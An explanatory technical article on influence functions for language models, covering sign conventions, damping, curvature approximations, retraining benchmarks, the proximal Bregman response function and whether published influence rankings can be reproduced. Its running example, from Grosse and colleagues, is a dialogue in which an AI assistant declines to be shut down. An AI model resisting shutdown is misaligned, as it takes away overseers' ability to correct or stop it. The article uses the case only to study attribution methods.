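# How approximation choices change influence estimates, and whether published rankings can be reproduced

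## What an influence ranking is and what it means to reproduce one

An influence ranking is a list of a model's training documents, ordered by an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular output. For language models, the estimate often comes from influence functions, a technique from 1970s robust statistics that Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. Researchers use the rankings to debug models and to study how they generalise, and some hope to use them to pay the owners of training data.

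*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) reports influence rankings for models of up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For the largest model, the top-ranked document was a science fiction passage in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top documents had little in common with the dialogue beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". Such rankings are used as evidence about why a model behaves as it does, so it matters whether a second team would get the same results.

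Two competent teams with the same model and corpus will often produce different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned language models, using 1,000 random documents for each model. Several of the methods compare gradients directly, while another corrects the same gradients for curvature, as influence functions do. The correlation between the rankings from these two kinds of method was negligible, even though the methods are closely related. When two teams' lists differ, either at least one estimate is poor or the teams have estimated different things, and telling which requires knowing what goes into a score.

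### The formula and its sign

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its loss. The loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it, and is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, and therefore how sharply the training loss curves. A gradient of the same size from a document shifts the parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves sharply. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. A query is a text and a quantity measured on it that someone wants to trace back to the training data.

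The influence formula combines these parts:

score = (query gradient)ᵀ H⁻¹ (document gradient)

The derivation starts from a model at the minimum of its average training loss over n documents. Giving one document slightly more weight moves the minimum by −H⁻¹ times that document's gradient, per unit of added weight. Removing the document changes its weight by −1/n, which reverses the direction of the shift. Multiplying the shift by the query gradient gives the predicted change in the query's loss. For removal, this change is the score divided by n, and dividing by n doesn't affect the ranking because n is the same for every document.

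A model with a single parameter θ illustrates the arithmetic. Let the training "documents" be the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and let the loss on a number z be (θ − z)²/2. Training gives the mean, θ = 3, and the Hessian is 1. For a query of 5, the query gradient is −2 and the document gradients are 2, 1 and −3, so the scores are −4, −2 and 6. Dividing the scores by three, the number of documents, predicts that removing each document in turn would change the query loss by −1.33, −0.67 and +2. Recomputing the mean without each document gives actual changes of −1.5, −0.875 and +4.125. The predicted order is correct, but the sizes are wrong because removing one document in three is far from the infinitesimal change the formula assumes.

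A positive score means that the document helped, because removing it would raise the loss on the query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use the same form and note that Koh and Liang's original has the opposite sign because it tracks the effect of adding weight. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, still use the original convention, in which a positive score marks a harmful document. A minus sign in front of the formula is not enough to tell which convention a paper follows. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, include one, but they measure the log-odds of the correct answer, which rise as the loss falls, so the two reversals cancel. A team that takes its formula from one paper and its reading of the signs from another can therefore reverse the entire ranking.

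Nobody can apply the formula exactly to a large network, because with p parameters, H has p² entries and the computation needed to invert it grows as p³. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model tiny by current standards, has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would fill about 60 petabytes at four bytes an entry. Unlimited hardware would not be enough, because the derivation assumes a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, and a neural network's loss can be flat in some directions, which leaves H without an inverse, or curve downwards in others. Practitioners therefore add a positive number λ to the diagonal of H, which is called damping, and replace H with an approximation that takes less computation, such as K-FAC, which works layer by layer. Both changes can alter what the scores estimate as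 well as their values. Grosse and colleagues, for example, treat their scores as estimates of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), a counterfactual that keeps the model close to its current state.

### From query to list

Someone who computes a ranking makes a series of choices, roughly in this order.

1. The query. For the shutdown dialogue, Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of the assistant's reply given the prompt. Other teams combine many queries into one by averaging their gradients.
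2. The checkpoint. Grosse and colleagues used the final weights from pretraining, although the assistant that wrote the reply was a fine-tuned model.
3. The candidate documents. Computing a gradient for every document in a pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining. For some queries Grosse and colleagues kept only the 10,000 sequences with the best word overlap, a filter that, by their own account, significantly biases the results. Sindlinger and colleagues instead drew a sample of about five million sentences. A document outside the candidate set cannot appear on the list, however influential it was.
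4. The curvature. This means choosing a substitute for the Hessian and the parameters that it covers. Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers, through which a transformer passes information between words.
5. The damping λ.
6. The normalisation. Some pipelines scale every gradient to the same length, so that a few documents with very large gradients do not dominate. The score then becomes a kind of cosine similarity, no longer an estimated change in loss.
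7. The sorting. The team orders the documents by signed score or by absolute size and cuts the list at some length k.

Three reasonable options at each step would make 2,187 different pipelines. A team also cannot tune the steps one at a time. Wang and colleagues varied such settings across several methods and found that the effect of one setting could depend on another, and that the best values changed with the dataset and model.

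*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library of the same name that makes many of these choices explicit. Users specify the Hessian substitute, the normalisation and the treatment of queries in a configuration file they can share. This helps others check a ranking, though the file cannot show whether the settings were good.

### Checking scores against retraining

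The most direct way to test a score is to retrain the model. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) describes how to do this with leave-one-out retraining. The first run trains on all the documents and records the loss on the query. The second run leaves out one document and uses the same settings and random initialisation. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives a positive number if the document helped, which matches the sign of the formula above. Each document needs its own training run, so the method takes a lot of compute.

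In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed a test that takes less computation, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which removes documents in bulk. The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and trains a new model on each. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its documents' scores. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For a set of queries, the tester averages the LDS across them. A higher sum of helpful scores predicts a lower loss, so the output must rise as the loss falls, as log-probability does.

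Suppose four documents, A, B, C and D, have scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2, and the tester retrains on four subsets of two documents each.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted order | Log-probability after retraining | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | −2.0 | 1 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | −2.6 | 3 |
| A, D | 3 | 3 | −2.3 | 2 |
| B, D | 1 | 4 | −3.1 | 4 |

The two orders differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0 places. Spearman's formula for m items without ties is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. With only four subsets, this is weak evidence of agreement, because one random order in six would do at least as well. Park and colleagues say a usable estimate needs 100 to 500 models.

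Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 400 times on subsets of a fine-tuning set and averaged the LDS over 50 queries. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, scored 0.983. SOURCE, a coarser version of the same idea, scored 0.387. Two influence-function methods scored lower still, EK-FAC at 0.257 and TrackStar, which compresses the gradients, at 0.184. Because MAGIC's additive scores predicted the retrained models' outputs almost perfectly, noise in the retraining cannot explain why the other methods did badly.

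Rank correlation can also compare two rankings directly, as in Schoenegger and Roth's study, but the result needs careful interpretation. Alongside the negligible correlation, Schoenegger and Roth report that the scores of gradient-based methods could predict, well above chance on most tasks, which of two documents the curvature-corrected method would rank higher. Uncorrelated rankings agree on only about half of all random pairs, but the prediction test can do better because it fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight may be negative. A perfectly reversed ranking therefore counts as perfectly predictable. This may be good enough for someone who wants a substitute that needs less compute and can calibrate it, but it doesn't help someone check a published list.

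Readers of an influence ranking mostly care about the top, so a natural measure is top-k overlap, the number of documents that two top-k lists share divided by k. Two top-10 lists with six documents in common have an overlap of 0.6. Some papers instead report the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared documents by the number of distinct documents on the two lists. In this example it is 6/14, or about 0.43. *Link Prediction or Perdition*, a study of unstable predictions in knowledge graphs, shows that either figure can be computed from the other when the lists are equally long.

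Neither figure accounts for order within the top ten. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026) also covers rank-biased overlap, which does so by giving more weight to agreement near the top. If two rankings of a million documents are identical except that the first ten and the next ten are swapped, their rank correlation is almost exactly 1, but their top-10 overlap is 0.

### Rerun, re-estimate, replication

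"Reproduce" has no settled meaning across the sciences. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" as getting them from new data on the same question. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. Influence rankings don't fit neatly into either scheme, because a team can train a new model on the same corpus. Three narrower terms avoid the confusion.

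A rerun puts the same materials through the same pipeline. It succeeds if it produces the same list, with scores that match up to rounding error, except that documents with nearly equal scores may trade places. The team needs the random seeds as well as the settings, since some pipelines compress gradients with random projections, and fitting EK-FAC involves sampling from the model's own predictions. A larger discrepancy suggests a bug or an unrecorded setting. A perfect match is not evidence that the scores are accurate, because a rerun repeats every error in the original.

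A re-estimate keeps the model and data the same but changes the pipeline. Its degree of success is measured by top-k overlap and rank correlation, judged against a tolerance that the teams set beforehand. This assumes that both pipelines estimate the same quantity. If one team scores the effect of removing a document from all of training and the other scores a small adjustment to the finished model, their lists may differ without either being wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears when the two pipelines share a shortcut, such as the same word-overlap filter, so a test against retrained models is still valuable.

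A replication repeats the analysis on a newly trained model, so it should not be expected to produce an identical list. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can yield different models, because the starting parameters and the batching of the data are random. K and Søgaard measured the effect of changing only the random initialisation of small image classifiers. On average, the top tenths of two leave-one-out rankings of handwritten digits shared 18.8% of their members, compared with the 10% expected by chance. These rankings came from actual retraining, with no influence formula involved. A fair standard for a replication is therefore the agreement between training runs that differ only in their random seeds. A replication may also succeed by reproducing a broader pattern, for example that fiction about reluctant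 computers keeps appearing near the top for the shutdown query, even if the particular passages change.

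## Deciding which question the estimate answers

Koh and Liang proposed influence functions as a fast substitute for leave-one-out retraining, and many readers still interpret the scores that way. In neural networks, however, the scores often match retraining results poorly. Researchers have argued for years about whether the scores are inaccurate or are good estimates of something else. The answer affects what a ranking means and what a second team should check it against.

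### The case that influence functions are fragile

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared influence scores with the results of retraining on increasingly large datasets. They began with Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, removed one training example, and continued from the trained weights for another 7,500 steps. They did this for the most influential sixth of the training examples and compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on one test flower.

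The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 for one trained without it. Damping may explain part of the difference, since the second network's Hessian could not be inverted until Basu and colleagues added 0.001 to its diagonal. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 units to 50, and dropped considerably at a depth of eight layers. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with a standard approximation made the correlations only slightly worse, so the approximation was not the main reason they were low.

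Larger image networks gave mixed results. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. Weight decay did not always help. One network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had a correlation of 0.63 with it and 0.73 without. The correlation also varied by test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 when Basu and colleagues trained the small network on a tenth of MNIST. Those figures cover the 100 training images with the highest scores. Correlations were much lower among images near the 30th percentile, so readers have more reason to trust the order at the top of a list than further down.

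Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, ran the Iris experiment 50 times to allow for differences in random initialisation. They confirmed that weight decay helps on Iris, but found that width and depth had no statistically significant effect on the correlation. They attribute the conflict with Basu and colleagues' results to statistical rigour, since the earlier study reported no significance tests. Whether width and depth matter remains unsettled, because the repeat's scores covered only the last layer of each network and could have missed an effect of the layers below. Epifano and colleagues also found low correlations on larger image networks.

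They suspect that the tests are at fault. They object to rank correlation because it was about 0.85 both in a case where the predicted and actual changes had similar shapes and in a case where they were far apart. This matters when using the size of the scores, but less for a ranking, which uses only their order. Their objection to the retraining procedure is more serious. When they retrained an MNIST network from its trained parameters, the test loss jumped sharply, which they took as a sign that the model had left its original minimum. The influence formula describes how one minimum shifts, so it cannot predict where a model ends up after jumping to another.

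### Five reasons for the mismatch

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the mismatch by identifying five differences between retraining and a computed score and measuring each one separately.

Leave-one-out retraining normally starts from the original random parameters, whereas the influence formula describes a change that starts from the finished model. If the loss has a single minimum, both starting points lead to the same result. A large network has many minima, so the result depends on where training starts. Bae and colleagues call the resulting difference the warm-start gap. Basu and colleagues had retrained from the finished model to save compute and reported that retraining from scratch gave similar results, but Bae and colleagues found that the gap was one of the main sources of mismatch between influence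 estimates and leave-one-out retraining.

Damping, which adds λ to the diagonal of the Hessian, creates a proximity gap. It is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² to the training loss, where θ* is the trained model's parameters. The penalty grows with the distance from θ*, so a damped score estimates the effect of removing a document when the parameters cannot move as freely as they would in retraining.

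The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training early. In the one-parameter model from the previous section, the training documents are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and full training gives θ = 3. Suppose the developer stops at θ = 2 and then resumes training without the document 2. The parameter moves to 3.5, the mean of 1 and 6. Two-thirds of that move, from 2 to 3, would have happened even with all three documents. Basu and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. Two more epochs of training on all the data lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. They warned that changes like this can swamp the effect of removing a single photograph.

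The linearisation error comes from treating a curved response as a straight line, which is why the formula underestimated the effect of removing document 6 in the one-parameter example. The solver error comes from approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

Bae and colleagues deliberately distinguish "gaps" from "errors". The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps each come from replacing the original counterfactual with a different one, so a score could be perfectly accurate for the new counterfactual and still differ from the result of retraining. Linearisation and the solver introduce errors, because they move the score away from the true value for a counterfactual that is already fixed.

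Bae and colleagues measured the five parts in a range of models by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, and recording how far each change moved the model's outputs on the training data. In logistic regression with weight decay, which has a single minimum, all five parts were very small. In neural networks, the three gaps dominated, and the two errors were at least ten times smaller in most cases. In a two-layer transformer language model trained for only ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest. They found no strong relationship with depth, and the linearisation error shrank as networks became wider. This is further reason to doubt that size alone makes the scores fragile.

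### The proximal Bregman response function

If the gaps are changes of target, it should be possible to write the new target down. Bae and colleagues did this with the PBRF. It starts from the current parameters θₛ, which need not be at a minimum, and gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term keeps the model's predictions on the n training documents close to what they are now. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above its tangent at the old ones. For a squared-error loss like the one in the one-parameter example, it is half the squared difference between the outputs. For a language model, minimising the divergence amounts to training the model on its own current predictions instead of the words that actually came next. The divergence is zero when the outputs have not changed,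 so θₛ counts as a minimum even if the developer stopped training early.

The second term reduces the weight of the document z by ε. Because this term has a minus sign, minimising the whole expression pushes up the loss on z. Setting ε to 1/n removes all the weight the document had in training. The third term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters near θₛ. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the objective as maximising the loss on the removed example within limits on how far the predictions and parameters may move.

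The usual damped formula follows from this objective when ε is small. Near θₛ, the curvature of the first term is G, the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is a substitute for the Hessian that leaves out the network's own second derivatives and has no negative curvature for common losses. The third term adds λ to the curvature in every direction. The second term pushes the parameters along the document's gradient with strength ε. The push and the resistance balance when the shift Δ satisfies

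(G + λI) Δ = ε × (document gradient)

where I is the identity matrix. Solving for Δ, multiplying by the query gradient and dropping the common factor ε gives

score = (query gradient)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ (document gradient)

This is the formula from the previous section with G + λI in place of H.

For one multilayer perceptron, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.032 with leave-one-out retraining and 0.974 with the PBRF. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are not inherently fragile, because they closely approximate the PBRF, whereas critics had tested them against retraining. They repeated the comparison on five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives the Spearman correlations, which matter more for a ranking.

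| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The match with the PBRF is better in every row, but the rankings agree less closely than the headline figure suggests. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF is 0.93, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.52. A few examples with large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the rest are poorly ordered. The figures are also imprecise, because with only 20 removed examples, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation of 0.2 or more in either direction.

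Much of the later work has accepted the reply, including Grosse and colleagues' study of language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF rather than as a flawed approximation to retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, already calls the PBRF a classical approach.

### One name, many targets

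The strong agreement with the PBRF follows partly from how the PBRF was defined. Bae and colleagues derived it by altering the retraining objective until it matched the conditions under which people use the formula, so only linearisation and the solver can make the score differ from the PBRF. A correlation of 0.974 shows that both errors were small in that network. This is useful, particularly for comparing solvers, but it is not evidence about what retraining the model would do.

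A second difficulty is that the PBRF's definition includes both the checkpoint θₛ and the damping value λ, so changing either one changes the target.

The one-parameter model shows the effect of the checkpoint, again with a query of 5 but without damping. If the developer trains fully, to θ = 3, the PBRF for removing the document 2 moves the parameter to 3.5 and lowers the query loss by 0.875. If the developer stops at θ = 2, the model already fits that document perfectly, so the document's gradient is zero and the PBRF predicts no change. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance that the PBRF rightly removes. In this example, though, the PBRF at the earlier checkpoint also misses a real effect of the document, since finishing the training gives θ = 3 with it and 3.5 without it.

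The damping λ can change the order of the documents as well as the size of their scores. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and a query gradient of 1 along each. Document A has a gradient of 0.1 along the second parameter only, and document B has a gradient of 1 along the first only. With λ = 0.01, A scores 5 and B scores about 1. With λ = 1, A scores about 0.1 and B scores 0.5. If the model is linear with a squared-error loss and the change in weight is infinitesimal, the formula is exact in both cases, so neither ranking contains an estimation error.

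Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, found a similar reversal in real data. They chose regularised logistic regression because it has a single minimum, which let them compute the comparisons accurately, and trained it on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They ranked the training examples by the effect of one gradient step on each example, and again by how the minimum would shift, which requires the inverse Hessian. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. These rankings correspond roughly to the two ends of the PBRF family. When λ is very small, the score corrects fully for curvature. As λ grows, G matters less and the order approaches that given by a single small gradient step.

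Li and colleagues also found that ranking examples by the effect of removing them could give a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, even when they computed both effects exactly. They call this specification mismatch, as opposed to approximation error. If two teams estimate the same quantity and disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which team made the approximation error.

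A difference in what two methods estimate can be mistaken for a difference in their quality. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA was more accurate than conjugate gradient, another method of multiplying by the inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping for the two methods. They also point out that stopping LiSSA early acts as extra damping, so the number of solver steps can also change the quantity being estimated.

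The PBRF is well defined once a team has stated the checkpoint, the damping, the loss, the training data and which parameters may move. A second team can then write down the same objective and, for a small model, minimise it directly. Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers, which implies a target in which those layers stay fixed. If a paper doesn't state these choices, its claim to estimate "the PBRF" could refer to any of a family of targets.

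### How long the prediction holds

The PBRF keeps the model near its current state by definition. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) covers what happens when training continues without that restriction. It examines five assumptions behind influence methods and concludes that four can be repaired.

The derivation usually assumes a convex loss, but Schioppa and colleagues prove that this assumption is unnecessary. If the gradient of the training loss is zero at the current parameters and the Hessian is invertible there, then after a slight change in a document's weight, the new loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives the direction to it. However, retraining is not guaranteed to end at that point.

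The second assumption is that inverting the Hessian is numerically stable. In their ResNet experiments, the most negative curvature was about −5 while the regularisation was around 0.0001, far too small to cancel it. To address this, they restrict the calculation to the directions with the strongest curvature and hold the others fixed.

The Hessian formula also ignores the path that training takes. TracIn, which adds up products of gradients at several checkpoints, includes the path but assumes that each step has no effect on later ones. Schioppa and colleagues derive an expression for the whole path that includes those effects.

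The fifth assumption is that the final parameters respond to a small change in weight roughly in a straight line. Schioppa and colleagues found no repair for this one. They trained two copies of a model from the same start, with the same batches, but changed the weight of some data by ε in one copy. They prove that the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change, and C sets the scale of the perturbation. If A is 1, the factor in brackets is about 8 when S is 1 and about 22,000 when S is 5. A tiny change in one document's weight can therefore grow until a straight-line prediction is useless.

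An upper bound could greatly overstate the distance, so Schioppa and colleagues also measured it. They gave extra weight to 16 training examples while training BERT, an early transformer language model, and a ResNet image classifier. The distance grew exponentially in both models. They then down-weighted 32 training examples one at a time and checked how well the influence scores predicted the changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily. Because the batches came in the same order in every run, random differences between runs cannot explain the decline.

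Bae and colleagues measured small linearisation errors because the PBRF penalises movement away from the current model, which keeps the straight-line approximation accurate. Schioppa and colleagues instead let training run on, and the approximation failed as the models drifted apart. The two accounts may describe much the same limit. Bae and colleagues note that, for a quadratic loss, stopping after a limited number of steps has a similar effect to a damping penalty. A damped score would then resemble a forecast for a bout of further training, with heavier damping corresponding to a shorter bout.

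Schioppa and colleagues therefore recommend testing influence functions on short fine-tuning runs and using them for such runs. To correct a wrong prediction, they used influence functions to find the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed those examples' labels to the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. This corrected far more of BERT's errors than the same treatment of random examples that shared the wrong label, but it improved the ResNet's success rate by only about 2%.

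### Whether users want this answer

A local answer is enough for some tasks. Someone who wants to find mislabelled examples or fix a wrong prediction is working with an existing model and does not need to know how a new one would behave. Bae and colleagues make this point in defence of the PBRF and show that the PBRF can identify mislabelled training examples.

Payment for training data is a harder case because an author who asks what a book contributed to a model presumably wants to know how the model would have turned out without it. The PBRF starts with a model already trained on the book and penalises departures from what it learned. A book could score low because the finished model predicts it well and the book's gradient is small, even if the book mattered a great deal earlier in training. Basing payments on these scores would require an argument that local influence is a fair measure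 of contribution, and a close match to the PBRF does not establish that.

Explanations of a model's behaviour fall somewhere in between. Grosse and colleagues tested their scores against the PBRF but say they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand. They expect it to miss the formation of complex circuits and large-scale reorganisations of what a model has learned. The shutdown ranking is evidence about which passages would most affect the reply if they were given slightly more or less weight while the finished model stayed close to its present state. It does not show whether a model trained without the spaceship passage would have agreed to be shut down.

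Developers choosing data for their next model need to know which examples will be useful in future training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by its usefulness for pretraining decisions, and warns that the examples that have influenced a model most so far may not be the best ones to train it on next. *Prototype Language Models* (2026), which proposes models with attribution built into their output layer, argues that an attribution method should allow calibration against retraining when the user wants to know the effect of retraining.

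Retraining is also an imperfect standard. Leave-one-out results vary between training runs and, as Sindlinger and colleagues note, can miss effects that belong to a group of documents. If a corpus contains a hundred near-copies of a news story, removing one may change almost nothing, although removing them all would matter. Basu and colleagues suggested measuring groups instead of single images on ImageNet, where the effect of one image was too small to separate from noise. A team that chooses retraining as its target has to say how many documents it removes at once, where training restarts, and whether the result describes one run or an average over many.

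## Setting the damping

Damping makes the curvature matrix invertible, but the damping strength λ also changes how much each direction in parameter space contributes to an influence score. Two reasonable values of λ can therefore rank different documents first. No single value is right for every purpose, because λ is part of the definition of the quantity being estimated.

### What λ does in each direction

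The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are perpendicular directions. Moving the parameters a small distance along one of them changes the gradient only along that direction. The rate of change is the eigenvalue μ, which is the curvature in that direction.

Let μₖ be the curvature along direction k, and let qₖ and dₖ be the components of the query gradient and the document gradient along it. Applying the inverse matrix means dividing by μₖ in each direction separately. Damping adds λ to every μₖ, as Grosse and colleagues note in their account of EK-FAC, so the damped formula becomes

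score = Σₖ qₖdₖ / (μₖ + λ)

Each direction contributes the product of two components, weighted by 1/(μₖ + λ). Damping lowers the weight by about 1% if μₖ is a hundred times λ, and halves it if the two are equal. If μₖ is far below λ, the weight stays close to 1/λ however flat the direction is. λ therefore acts as a soft cut-off between the directions that receive the full curvature correction and those that do not.

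When λ is very small, flat directions dominate. A direction with a curvature of 0.0001 has nearly 10,000 times the weight of one with a curvature of 1, so a small gradient component in the flat direction can outweigh a large one in the steep direction. There is a case for favouring flat directions, because small changes in steep ones strongly alter the model's predictions on the reference data. According to *Steering by Influence*, the correction therefore favours documents with a specific effect over those that perturb the model broadly.

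When λ is much larger than every curvature, all the weights are about 1/λ, which gives the same ranking as the plain dot product of the two gradients. Grosse and colleagues tested this extreme by replacing the Gauss-Newton matrix with the identity matrix. In their 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences had no noticeable relationship with the query, whereas the top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with it.

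These limits can fail for the Hessian itself, which may have negative curvature. If a direction has a curvature of −0.01, its weight changes from 10,000 to −10,000 when λ falls from 0.0101 to 0.0099. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), which damps the true Hessian, avoids this by choosing λ together with the solver's step size so that the solver converges. That requires λ to exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature. In the ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the most negative curvature was about −5, so λ would have to be above 5. This would largely remove the curvature correction in every direction whose curvature is much smaller than 5 in magnitude.

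### A reversal worked through

Suppose a model has two directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.01. The query gradient is (1, 0.1). Document A has the gradient (1, 0), and document B has (0, 0.1). With damping λ, A's score is 1/(10 + λ), and B's is 0.01/(0.01 + λ).

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.909 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.500 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | A |
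| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | A |

Setting the two scores equal gives 0.01 + λ = 0.01 × (10 + λ), so the order flips at λ = 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091. Across the table, B's score falls by a factor of about 90, while A's barely changes because its direction is steep.

Changing the damping can also flip the sign of a score. The score of a document with the gradient (1, −0.1) equals A's score minus B's, which is −0.81 at λ = 0.001 and +0.08 at λ = 1. A team using the smaller λ would list the document as harmful, while a team using the larger one would list it as helpful.

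As λ rises, a pair of documents can change places up to p − 1 times, where p is the number of directions. With three or more directions, finding the same order at two values of λ therefore does not prove that it holds for every value between them.

An iterative solver that stops early can cause the same reversal even when λ is unchanged. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that, for a common type of solver, J steps of size α add approximately 1/(αJ) to the damping. Suppose a team sets λ = 0.001 in the example above and stops after 1,000 steps of size 0.01. The extra damping is about 0.1, enough to pass the crossing point. Computing those steps exactly gives A 0.100 and B 0.095, so A leads. A fully converged solver at the same λ would put B ahead by nine to one.

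### Flat directions carry signal as well as noise

An experiment in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* suggests that flat directions contain useful information as well as noise, so heavy damping may not always help. For classifiers trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with λ = 0.0001, the researchers kept only the directions with curvature above a cut-off, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. They then recalculated the LDS, the rank correlation with the outputs of retrained models. Keeping only the steep directions lowered the LDS considerably. The LDS also kept rising as the solver worked on flatter directions, even after it had converged in the steep ones.

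But increasing the damping can also improve the LDS, as Wang and colleagues found in the largest study of these settings. They tested influence functions with three ways of handling the inverse Hessian, along with TracIn and two methods that compress the gradients, TRAK and LoGra. The models were a small network trained on MNIST, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2 (two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs), and GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. In each test they varied one or two settings around the published defaults, held the rest fixed, and calculated the LDS from 50 retrained models. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500, so small differences in these results mean little.

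For influence functions with the conjugate gradient solver, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. This gain may reflect a smaller estimation error as well as a λ that better suits the LDS. By default, the study stopped conjugate gradient after ten steps, and a larger λ makes the curvatures more equal, so the solver needs fewer steps.

The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues observed that as λ grows, the LDS often rises to a single peak and then falls, plausibly because too little damping magnifies errors in the flattest directions and too much removes useful information from moderately flat ones. The peak's location depends on the dataset and model. They also tried setting λ at a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, but no single quantile worked well in every case.

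### Why compressed gradients are more sensitive

TRAK and LoGra save memory by projecting each gradient to a shorter list of numbers, whose length is called the projection dimension. A longer list preserves more information, so Park and colleagues were puzzled to find that TRAK's LDS could fall as the dimension rose. Wang and colleagues traced the fall to damping. TRAK did badly at a dimension of 8,192 with a low λ, but after they tuned λ, higher dimensions gave a better LDS than lower ones. For both TRAK and LoGra, the LDS became more sensitive to λ as the dimension grew. A team that raises the dimension but keeps its old λ could wrongly conclude that the extra information was harmful.

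Wang and colleagues attribute this to the curvature matrix coming closer to having no inverse as the dimension increases. These methods typically build the matrix from the training gradients, and a matrix built from n gradients has at most n non-zero eigenvalues.

Earlier evidence from image generators fits this account. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) studied diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. They compared EK-FAC with TRAK and D-TRAK, a TRAK variant that uses a different loss, over a range of λ. For their benchmarks on CIFAR photographs, they trained 500 models per benchmark, five on each of 100 random halves of the data.

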